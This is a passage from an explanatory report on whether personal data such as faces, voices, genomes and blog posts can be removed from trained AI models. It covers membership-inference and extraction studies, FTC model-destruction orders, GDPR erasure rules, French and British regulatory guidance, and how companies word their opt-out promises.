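Dorota is therefore much easier to detect if the supplier trained only on the members of a small gym chain than if it trained on 100,000 people. But the models trained on 1,000 people were also the worst at recognising faces, so a supplier would have trouble selling one.

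A difference between photographs can also look like a sign of training in the test. Öztürk and Marcel compared two sets of pictures of the same 500 people, one with only frontal views and one that included profiles. The profiles made the templates less consistent. For a model trained on 100,000 people, a shift of that size would raise the result by 0.26, while training itself raised it only 0.21 above chance. Dorota's gym pictures all show her facing the same camera. An auditor who compared them with strangers' holiday photographs might wrongly conclude that a model had trained on her.

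None of these tests recovers a picture of Dorota, since the tester has to provide the pictures. But if the supplier trained the model only on the gym's members, the tests could still reveal that she belonged to the gym.

Some developers train on computer-generated faces to avoid using real ones, but the generator has usually learned from photographs of real people. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) tested face recognition models trained on eleven synthetic datasets. Its attack identified the right synthetic dataset every time, and in 54.5% of cases it also identified the real dataset behind the generator. These results concern whole datasets and don't show that anyone could trace an individual person. But earlier research found real photographs that were unusually similar to synthetic ones, and combining the two methods could lead from a finished model back to real people.

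### Voices

Researchers have adapted the membership test to models that recognise speakers. Models that generate speech raise a different problem, because many can imitate a voice from a short recording even if they never trained on that person's voice. A speech model retrained without Dorota's recordings would meet the usual standard for unlearning, yet it could still imitate her from a voicemail.

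Work on "speaker unlearning" therefore tries to stop models from imitating particular people's voices. The method in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) trains the model to respond with some randomness when given a recording of a person who has opted out, so that it no longer copies that voice. The model's imitations of other people became only 2.6% less similar to their real voices.

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, object that methods based on retraining are expensive and work only for speakers in the training data. Their method leaves the weights unchanged. While the model is running, it alters the internal numbers that carry the speaker's identity and tries to preserve others, such as those for emotion. It also works for speakers the model never trained on, so it could help far more people than deletion could. But because it only suppresses the speaker's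 identity, it offers little protection once the weights are public.

Blocking a particular voice also requires a way to recognise it. Dorota would probably have to give the developer a recording of her voice, and the developer would then have a new biometric record to protect.

### Genomes

A genomic language model predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as an ordinary language model predicts the next word. In principle, it can therefore reproduce training data.

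In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a version of the model Evo 2 with 7 billion weights would reproduce its training data. They gave it 300 or 500 letters from a known sequence and had it generate the next 5,000, up to 30 times for each prompt. The outputs should differ each time unless the model has memorized the sequence, so they looked for groups of at least eight nearly identical outputs.

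They aimed for about 2.7 million answers and found 888 such groups. In 85 of these groups, an answer matched at least 500 letters of a training sequence with 99% agreement. The longest match covered all 5,000 letters.

But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match doesn't prove that the model memorised one particular sequence. Mao and colleagues applied stricter filters, which removed repetitive DNA and required a match to a single record in the part of the training data they searched. Only 22 groups passed. They then excluded matches that had a close relative in the collection that supplied the openings. With a cut-off of 99% similarity, 11 of the 22 remained. At 98%, only four did, and they came from two regions of DNA. The model seems to have memorised some sequences, but the best evidence is a handful of cases.

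All of this DNA came from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry. Reproduced human DNA would often reveal less about an individual, because most human DNA is the same in everyone. Dorota's genotype file covers about one letter in 5,000, so a reproduced stretch of 5,000 letters would include about one position from her file. Identifying someone takes a few hundred such positions, so an attacker would need many stretches of this length and would have to know that they all came from the same person.

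Small datasets are riskier. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four models on only 1,000 sequences, after planting 100 random 64-letter sequences among them, some once and others up to 20 times. They then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and tried to recover the rest.

The smallest model revealed about a tenth of the sequences planted once in its training data and at least 88% of those planted 20 times. The largest, an earlier version of Evo, revealed every planted sequence in all three tests on real DNA, even those planted only once. Membership inference worked moderately well on all four models, scoring between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

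This is close to a worst case. The researchers planted 900 copies alongside the 1,000 genuine sequences, and the DNA came from sources such as yeast and *E. coli*, not from patients. Still, a hospital might well train a large model further on data from a small group of patients. Nemecek and colleagues trained Evo through an adapter, which a developer can later delete, but using one didn't prevent memorisation.

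The drug company's model, by contrast, predicts disease risk and can't write out DNA. It is more likely to reveal that Dorota's file was in the training data, just as the published averages of a genetic study can reveal who took part. Nemecek and colleagues summarise earlier work in which differential privacy protected models that predict traits from DNA against this kind of leak, known as membership inference, but made the models less useful.

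### Orders to destroy models

If a company deletes every copy of a model, it doesn't need to find the influence of Dorota's data inside it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has demanded such deletions in several cases. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users and their friends through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019, an early deletion order, required the company to delete the data and anything derived from them, even in part, "including any algorithms or equations". It had ten days after the order took effect to do this, and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and had not responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute,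 so there was little reason to expect a statement.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company extracted millions of faces from users' photographs between 2017 and 2019 and combined them with public collections to make four training datasets. It discarded the technology developed with the first two. It used the technology from the fourth in the app and in Paravision, a face recognition service for businesses. Everalbum had also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photographs, but until October 2019 it kept all of them.

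The settlement became final in May 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photographs from deactivated accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face templates of users who had not consented to them, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. The rule for models had no exception for consent, so Everalbum had to destroy even the models developed from the fourth dataset, which included only users who had turned on face recognition.

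Later orders used similar terms. In 2022 a court approved a settlement over Kurbo, a weight management app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had marketed to children as young as eight. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the settlement required the companies to destroy, within 90 days, any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. The companies also had to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department.

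In December 2023 the FTC announced a proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. According to the announcement, Rite Aid would have to delete the pictures and "any algorithms or other products that were developed using those images and photos". It would also have to direct third parties to delete theirs, which matters because Rite Aid had hired two companies to help build the database.

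### What anyone checked

The proof of deletion in Everalbum's case was a set of sworn statements. The FTC could request records and interview willing employees, but the order did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's computers. Because lying under oath is a crime, the statements are better evidence than a customer service email, but they still depend on the company having found every copy.

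The FTC (2021) promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report after a request from the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group. The company renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. In its report, it covers the deletions in one sentence, confirming that it submitted the statements on time. It adds that the technology it now sells was not trained on any data from Ever and ranks among the best in the world, so it apparently stayed in business after losing its old models.

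A more recent case shows how informal such assurances can be. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company, which broke OkCupid's own privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner in March 2026, with no financial penalty. The settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*.

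Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. Nine days later it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Clarifai had received the photographs nearly 12 years earlier.

Unlike Everalbum and Clarifai, Clearview AI did not cooperate. The American company collected billions of photographs from the web and sells face searches to the police. France's data protection authority ordered it in 2021 to delete its data on people in France, fined it €20 million in 2022, and added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it had complied. Clearview had no office in the European Union, so the regulator had few ways to make it comply. Its chief executive also argued that nobody can tell from a public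 photograph whether a person is French. This does make it hard to carry out an order that covers only one country's residents, but Clearview created the problem by collecting faces without asking where people live.

### Is destruction a good remedy?

Destroying a model avoids the hardest technical questions about unlearning. Nobody has to measure how much Dorota's photograph changed the weights, because the orders cover models built even partly from the data. The company only has to find and delete files, which is difficult but much better understood.

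Deleting the trained model also takes away the company's profit from the violation. Yoon and colleagues argue that a company that deletes only the source files has "laundered the benefit of the violation into a permanent commercial asset". If the expected penalty is less than the price of a licence, taking the data is cheaper. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra similarly said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built from improperly obtained data. Forfeiture was especially important in this case because the FTC had no power to fine Everalbum for a first offence.

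Having to destroy a model hurts some companies more than others. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that the threat of losing a vital business asset deters companies more than a relatively small fine does. That may well be true of a small company with one product. But LexBlog points out that a large company can probably absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks. The largest models would take longer to rebuild, but a rich company can still recover more easily than a poor one.

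Destroying a model also affects people who did nothing wrong. If a court ordered the drug company to destroy its risk model, patients whose doctors used it would lose it, even if all the other participants had consented. That may be fair when a company obtained most of its data unlawfully, but it would be a poor response to one person's change of mind. A company that trained a model on data from 100,000 people might receive such requests every month. Retraining without Dorota's file would meet her request and leave the patients with a model.

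Once a developer has published a model's weights, destroying its own copy does not affect the copies other people have downloaded. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later ordered to destroy. The Everalbum order binds the company and people acting with it who know about the order. It would not obviously apply to a stranger who had downloaded a model years earlier.

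Models built from the first model are even harder to deal with. Suppose the gym's supplier uses its old model to label new photographs, trains a second model on the labels, and then destroys the first. The second model learned from a model trained on Dorota's picture, though it never trained on the picture itself. Cambridge Analytica had to delete anything that "originated", even in part, from the data, which might cover the second model. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" the users' biometric information, which is more open to dispute. Someone would also have to find out where the labels came from.

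### A database and a model compared

| | Biometric database | Genetic database | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the record? | In a picture, a template or both | In a genotype file, and in any stored saliva | Any trace is spread across weights that everyone's data shaped |
| Can anyone find it? | Yes, by name or by matching a new picture | Yes, by name or by matching DNA | Usually not, though a test may suggest that the model trained on it |
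| Who else may hold copies? | Backup services, suppliers, business partners, thieves | Laboratories and research partners; relatives carry parts of the same sequence | Anyone who downloaded the weights; derived models may keep some influence |
| Who else is affected? | Few people, if each record is separate | Relatives, whom the record also describes | Users of the model, and other people whose data trained it |
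| Can it be replaced? | A protected template can; a face or finger can't | No | The developer can train a new model without the record, at a cost |
| How can the holder prove deletion? | Sworn statement, inspection or outside certificate, none of which rules out a hidden copy | The same, plus evidence that the laboratory destroyed the sample | Proof of retraining, or a sworn statement that every copy of the model is gone |

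The table misleads by treating all three as places that hold Dorota's record. Anyone who opens her genotype file can read her DNA. The supplier's face recognition model may contain nothing recoverable about her, especially if the supplier also trained it on 100,000 other people. Removing her from the model is harder than removing her from the database, but that doesn't make the model the greater danger to her. If she has time to pursue only one of these companies, she should probably ask the drug company to delete its copy of her genotype file.

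## What does data protection law require once a record has shaped a model?

If Dorota lives in the European Union, she can ask the drug company and the others for deletion under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same article when it left the EU. Article 17, adopted in 2016, does not mention trained models, so regulators have had to work out how it applies to them.

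### The right to erasure

Article 17 gives a person the right to have a controller erase "personal data concerning him or her" without undue delay. One of six grounds must apply:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
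- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

The gym no longer needs Dorota's photograph once she leaves. The ancestry company and the drug company probably relied on her consent, which she can withdraw. The language model developer never asked for her consent. Companies that train on scraped text usually rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing their interests against those of the people in the data. Dorota would therefore have to object for reasons specific to her situation, and the developer could refuse if it had compelling grounds.

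Her posts about her bowel disease are also health data, which organisations may use only with a special justification. One is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data, as Dorota arguably did by blogging about her disease. That justification would not cover a friend's post wishing her a quick recovery.

Article 17 also has five exceptions. Four protect freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, and legal claims. The fifth protects archiving, research or statistics, but only where erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. A laboratory that must keep test results can rely on its legal duty. The drug company might rely on the research exception, but losing one file among many thousands rarely harms a study seriously.

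None of the exceptions covers erasure that is difficult or expensive, although legislators did consider cost in neighbouring rules. A controller that has published someone's data must take only reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the erasure request. Article 19 similarly excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this would take disproportionate effort. The law makes no such allowance for the controller's own copies, which suggests that it must erase them whatever the cost. This is a good argument for making developers retrain. Developers can reply that deciding an objection already involves weighing their interests against the person's, and that the cost of retraining should count among their interests.

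The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but it has a separate right to "restriction of processing", under which a controller keeps the data but mostly stops using them. Erasure must therefore mean more than keeping data out of use.

### Does a model contain personal data?

Article 17 covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If the weights contain no such information about Dorota, she has no right to make the developer change them, however much her posts influenced them.

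Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) defended this view for all language models in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). The weights only make some pieces of words more likely to follow others. According to a summary by datenrecht.ch, the authority concluded that people's rights could apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Under this view, Dorota could complain if a chatbot named her disease, but she could not demand that the model's weights be changed.

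This view suits companies that build products on other people's models. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the opposing view would require such a company to find out whether anyone could extract personal data from the model and, if so, whether the developer had trained it lawfully.

But a compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, and a company could hardly refuse to erase Dorota's genotype file because it had compressed it. A model that could reproduce Dorota's blog as fully as Llama 3.1 70B reproduces a Harry Potter book would be as useful as a copy to anyone who wanted to read it. A compressed file gives back everything, whereas a model gives back only what it has memorised, which is a reason to check what a particular model has memorised rather than exempt all models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language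 Models* (2025) argues that memorisation can make a model personal data, and points out that models can store facts about people without storing the exact text.

According to Pesch (2025), who cites two independent sources, the Hamburg data protection authority seems to have explicitly given up its view at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

The EDPB (2024) rejected a single answer to whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, such a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that the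 context of a model's release matters, which is sensible because people who can download the weights can try many more attacks.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and a small risk per answer can become a large one over many answers. If a chatbot reveals Dorota's phone number once in every 10 million answers and gives a billion answers a day, it reveals her number about 100 times a day.

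The test also applies to the model as a whole. A model that has memorised a politician's biography isn't anonymous, but it may contain nothing about Dorota, so she still has to establish that it contains personal data of hers to erase.

The test also doesn't match the retraining standard used in research on unlearning. If her posts taught the model some grammar but nothing about her, Article 17 doesn't require the developer to remove their influence on the weights. Conversely, a model retrained without her blog meets the research standard, but it still contains her personal data if it learned about her disease from her friend's post.

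### California's answer

California's AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". These include compressed and encrypted files, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A Californian company therefore can't avoid the law just by arguing that a model consists only of numbers.

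This would probably not help Dorota with her blog, even if she lived in California. The state's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and state law's definition of personal information excludes much of what people have made public themselves. She would have a better claim over conversations she had typed into a chatbot, if the developer had trained on them.

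The words "capable of outputting" are also open to dispute. A developer might claim that a system with a perfect output filter is no longer capable of revealing her disease, although its weights haven't changed. The European test, by contrast, covers extraction from the model as well as answers to queries.

### Two courts on whether weights hold copies

In November 2025 two courts had to decide a similar question in copyright cases, and reached different results within a week of each other.

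In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photograph agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs, even though they had influenced its weights.

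*GEMA v OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law even though the words existed in the models only as probabilities spread over many weights. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for analysis, did not cover memorisation.

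The courts reached different results partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that closely matched the lyrics, while the London court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. Both could be right about the works in front of them, because models memorise some works and not others. But the courts also approached the weights differently. The Munich court treated the ability to extract the lyrics as good evidence that the model contained a copy, whereas the London court rested its decision on the model itself storing no copy. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

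Dorota could rely on the Munich reasoning if a chatbot reproduced the text of her blog. But copyright doesn't fit most personal data well, because a model can reveal the data without copying any text. Output that describes her disease in different words still reveals her health data.

### The French procedure

The most detailed official instructions on what a developer should do next are in CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). The CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. For such models, its guidance amounts to this procedure:

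1. The developer tries to find the person in the training data. If it can't, it tells them what further information would help.
2. It tests whether the model has memorised anything about them.
3. It weighs the harm to the person against the cost and difficulty of retraining.
4. If retraining is proportionate, it removes the data and retrains, and may handle several requests together.
5. If retraining is disproportionate, or can't happen soon enough, it filters the system's outputs.
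6. It watches for better techniques, because a request it can refuse today may be one it must grant later.

#### Finding Dorota

Dorota could give the developer the address of her blog or her username. The developer may also ask her for prompts she thinks reveal her data. The CNIL recommends that the developer also run carefully chosen prompts of its own.

This leaves part of the work to the person with the least access to the model. A failed search also proves little, and the CNIL allows for this. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, it should tell Dorota that the model may have memorised her data and, if it still has the training data, confirm that it trained on her posts. That would be much more useful to her than hearing that her data has been deleted.

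#### Deciding whether to retrain

The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase their data. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model gives the public accurate information about the roles of such people and retraining would be very expensive. In the second, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer hadn't objected to being in the training data.

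Dorota's blog falls between the two. Information about her disease is more sensitive than information about a politician's job, but retraining the language model would cost far more than retraining a typical insurance model, so she would probably get a filter instead. She has a stronger case for retraining the drug company's model, if that model reveals anything about her, because genetic data are sensitive and a disease-risk model is usually much smaller than a language model.

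The legal reason for weighing cost is also weaker in the drug company's case. The CNIL says that the right to erasure "essentially results from the right to object", which involves a balance of interests. That fits a developer that relied on legitimate interest. But if Dorota consented to the use of her genotype file and then withdraws consent, the relevant ground for erasure in Article 17 doesn't require that balancing. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but the company would need another legal basis to keep any of her data that the model still contains.

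#### Retraining in batches

The GDPR gives controllers one month to answer a request, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. If retraining takes about seven weeks, as it might for a model with 8 billion weights, a developer could collect requests for a month, retrain once and still finish within three months, provided it started promptly and could spare the chips. The largest models would take too long to retrain, so the CNIL suggests using filters until the next planned training run.

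The developer must then give its users the new version, and may have to require them by contract to use it. The CNIL also wants the developer to encourage anyone who has an earlier version to delete it.

#### Filtering instead

A filter must be effective and robust, which the CNIL takes to mean that nobody can circumvent it. The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have complained. For example, software could detect and replace names in a chatbot's answers if the chatbot has no need to produce personal data. If the developer does use a list, it has to keep the list secure and check whether the filter reveals who is on it. Users could infer that Dorota Wilk is on the list, for instance, if the chatbot discussed every patient blogger except her.

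The CNIL says a filter works "without deleting data from the model itself". It is hard to call that erasure, particularly when the GDPR has a separate term, "restriction of processing", for keeping data and limiting their use.

The best argument on the other side is an analogy to search engines. The EU's highest court has applied the right to erasure to search results. After a successful request, a search engine stops listing a page in searches for the person's name, but the page stays online and may still appear in other searches. A developer might argue that a chatbot should likewise only have to stop giving out the information when asked about the person, even if the model still retains it.

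The comparison with search engines works best when the chatbot's answers are the only source of harm. A search engine's listing makes scattered pages about a person easy to find, and removing the listing stops that. But a developer that filters its chatbot still has a model from which someone might extract Dorota's data. Taken literally, the requirement that nobody can circumvent the filter would rule out most filters now in use.

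#### What changed after 2024

Much of this guidance is more favourable to developers than the version of July 2024, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024):

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers should consider it unless it is disproportionate | Developers may still have to retrain, but the text gives more weight to cost and includes an example of a justified refusal |
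| Output filters | Not offered as a remedy | Recommended when retraining is disproportionate |
| Addresses of scraped pages | Developers must keep them | Keeping them is useful but optional |
| Preparing for requests | Wait between collecting data and training, so that people have time to object | Anonymise the training data or, failing that, make sure the model is anonymous |

The change on web addresses could matter a good deal to Dorota. Without them, the developer may be unable to find her posts, and a developer that can't identify people doesn't have to keep the training data in case someone asks for retraining. It can therefore reduce its later duties by keeping poorer records. The change has a respectable reason, since a searchable archive of everyone's scraped data is itself a privacy risk. But Dorota loses most from it, because a developer that has discarded the archive can't easily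 retrain without her posts.

### The British consultation

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked in May 2024 how generative AI developers could respect people's rights over their data. It summarised the answers that December in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). The chapter on this question, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, reports 28 responses from organisations, 11 of them in the creative industries.

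Developers and industry groups mostly said that retraining a model to erase the influence of someone's data was impractical or technically impossible. They preferred output filters. Some trade bodies also argued that the data in a model aren't personal if the developer can't tell whom they relate to.

Civil society groups replied that developing and using a model is unlawful if its developers can't uphold people's rights, and that those developers should retrain on lawfully obtained data. The groups also doubted that filters would work, because users can often get round them with carefully worded prompts.

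The groups have a strong point about responsibility, because the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. A developer that designs a system without any means of erasure shouldn't be able to use that as an excuse. But the groups' conclusion is too broad if it covers every request a developer can't fulfil. Article 17 lets a controller refuse some requests, and a model may contain nothing about the person asking.

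The ICO took a fairly strict position between the two. Developers had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures for honouring people's rights, and it warned that without effective tools their processing might be unlawful. If a model contains personal data, developers need a way to handle requests about the model as well as the training data. The ICO wrote that filters might not be enough because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". This view is closer to the wording of Article 17 than the later French guidance is.

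### Ten developers make commitments

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their practices or promised to. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Their commitments covered clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. X.AI was not among the ten because the regulator was already investigating it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

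The examples in that report mostly concern documentation. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would document its training data, safety measures and exclusion filters in more detail. These changes could help Dorota find out what happened to her blog and perhaps object before the next training run, but they don't remove anything from an existing model.

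The ICO acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Drawing on a news report, Heaton (2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*) lists removing a person's details from a trained model among the problems the regulator accepts are still open.

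Two years earlier, the ICO had warned developers that they might be breaking the law. Now it was also asking the government to examine where the law conflicts with the technology. That may lead to clearer rules, but developers could also learn that regulators will discuss changing the law if enough of them adopt a practice that makes compliance difficult. Meanwhile, people's data remains at risk. Poireault reports that the regulator was concerned about growing evidence that people can extract training data, including email signatures and passwords, from models.

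### Stopping the problem before training

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, concentrate on what developers collect from sources such as blogs. A developer that relies on legitimate interest must show that it has such an interest, that it needs the personal data, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

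The draft recommends precise criteria for collection and filters that exclude certain kinds of data. It also recommends that developers skip websites that clearly oppose scraping and websites that by their nature contain certain types of data. A forum for people with bowel disease would be an obvious site to skip, but developers could much more easily miss a general blog host where Dorota's posts sit among millions about gardening.

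For sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists four conditions under which the usual ban on processing such data might not apply. The activity must resemble that of a search engine, the developer must not have intended to collect the sensitive data, it must have been genuinely difficult to know beforehand that scraping would capture the data, and the developer must take measures to prevent the data from spreading.

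Search engines got this more lenient treatment in a case about requests to remove links. The court required them to act when someone asked, but not to check every page in advance. A search engine can easily find a link and stop showing it. A developer that has already trained on Dorota's posts may be unable to find her data in the weights, let alone remove it. If developers get the same leniency when they collect data, there is a good case for requiring them to be able to act on requests nearly as well as a search engine can.

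### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital rules that includes several changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the proposal and must agree on a text before it becomes law.

One proposed change would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to safeguards. These include an unconditional right to object, so Dorota would no longer have to give reasons relating to her situation. The right would be most useful before training, when a developer can still leave her posts out, and less useful to someone who learned about the training afterwards.

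Another proposed change would make the definition of personal data depend more explicitly on who holds the information. Information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. A developer might then argue, much like the trade bodies in Britain, that it cannot link anything in the weights to Dorota. She could answer that it can make the link by typing her name into its own chatbot.

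The proposal deals most directly with sensitive data that remain in a training dataset or a model despite a developer's efforts to avoid them. A developer that finds such data would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would have to protect the data effectively from being used to produce outputs or from reaching third parties. For health data like Dorota's, this would give filtering and similar measures a clear basis in legislation. It would also distinguish these measures from removal, since a developer could rely on them only where it had not removed the data.

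## Which promises of reversibility can developers and regulators honestly make?

The Digital Omnibus would distinguish filtering from removal in law. Developers should make the same distinction in what they tell people like Dorota. Some do this much better than others.

### What companies promise now

Suppose Dorota also talks to chatbots and turns off the settings that let companies train on her conversations. This could affect her future conversations, the old ones companies have stored, and the models already trained on them.

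In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic says that after a user opts out, it won't train on new chats and will leave stored ones out of future training runs. But the data stays in training that has already started and "in models that have already been trained". Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety software flags, for example to improve models that detect harmful content.

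LinkedIn is about as clear, telling users that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024). A year later, Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) found the same warning next to a setting that was on by default.

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, and doesn't mention stored ones or finished models. Google makes a similar promise about future chats in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, unless the user sends feedback. Deleting old chats doesn't remove all of them, because human reviewers read some and Google keeps those for up to three years. Google first disconnects them from the user's account, which protects privacy but leaves the user unable to delete them.

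Microsoft has described its opt-out in two ways. On a page about the older version of its Copilot app, it writes that opting out excludes "future conversation activities" from training. In a privacy FAQ, as of December 2025, it promised to exclude "past, present, and future conversations". Microsoft probably meant that it would stop using old conversations in later training, but a user could easily conclude that the setting also changes models already trained on them, which no such setting does.

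Dorota's blog is a different case because she never gave it to a developer. Anthropic accepts erasure requests about text from the web, but warns that it doesn't link personal data in its training set to individuals, which limits its ability to find a particular person's data. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it adds that people's rights over the training dataset are limited and that acting on requests can be complex.

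*Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI treats an erasure request as a request to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Dorota would have to send proof of identity, links to chats that reveal her disease, and detailed reasons. OpenAI gives extra weight to health information, particularly if the person didn't mean to make it public, but Dorota published hers on a blog. OpenAI accurately describes the result as preventing the data from appearing in responses, though the title's phrase "personal data removal" suggests more.

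In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI also states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This general claim is hard to defend, given the Munich judgment about song lyrics and the experiments that extracted most of a novel from another company's model. It would be more accurate to say that a model keeps little of its training text but may memorise some of it.

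Hamburg's data protection authority was blunter than any of these companies. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), it told Facebook and Instagram users that a later objection can't reverse training, because the data is "irrevocably incorporated" and nobody can currently remove its influence. This is right in practice for Llama models whose weights people have already downloaded. It goes a little too far as a general statement, since a developer can train a new model without someone's data and retire the old one.

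### Offers to take it out later

Musicians have probably heard a bolder promise, that an AI company can always take their music out again if they don't like how it is used. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* describes this as the usual pitch. Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy launched the Machine Unlearning Research Hub in 2026 to collect research on whether such removal is possible. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports Castle's warning that a contract to leave a song out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten it. Neither article names a company that made the promise, so it is hard to know how common the promise is.

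Hirundo, which sells unlearning software to businesses, advertises "retroactive removal of data from AI models" in material on the World Intellectual Property Organization's website. It promises "deep removal" at a fraction of the cost of retraining, with no collateral damage to the model. In academic experiments, models that seemed to have unlearned a text often produced it again after someone rounded their weights or trained them a little further. A customer should therefore ask Hirundo whether its results hold up after both changes, and how its treated models compare with models retrained without the data. Unless the answers are good, it would be safer to tell people that the model is less likely to reveal their data than that the data is gone.

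### Seven promises, from weakest to strongest

The table shows how a developer could word seven promises to Dorota. The dates and the number of posts are invented.

| Promise | Honest wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| No future collection | "From 1 February our crawler will skip your blog. We may still collect copies of your posts from other sites." | "We don't use your blog for AI." |
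| Deletion from the dataset | "We have deleted the 300 posts we found from our training data. The last backup expires on 1 March. Our existing models have not changed." | "We have deleted your data." |
| Exclusion from the next model | "The training run that starts in April will not use these posts. Our current model did use them." | "Opting out covers your past, present and future posts." |
| Blocked outputs | "We have added a filter to stop our chatbot from discussing your health. The model may still contain the information, and someone may get round the filter." | "Our AI has forgotten you." |
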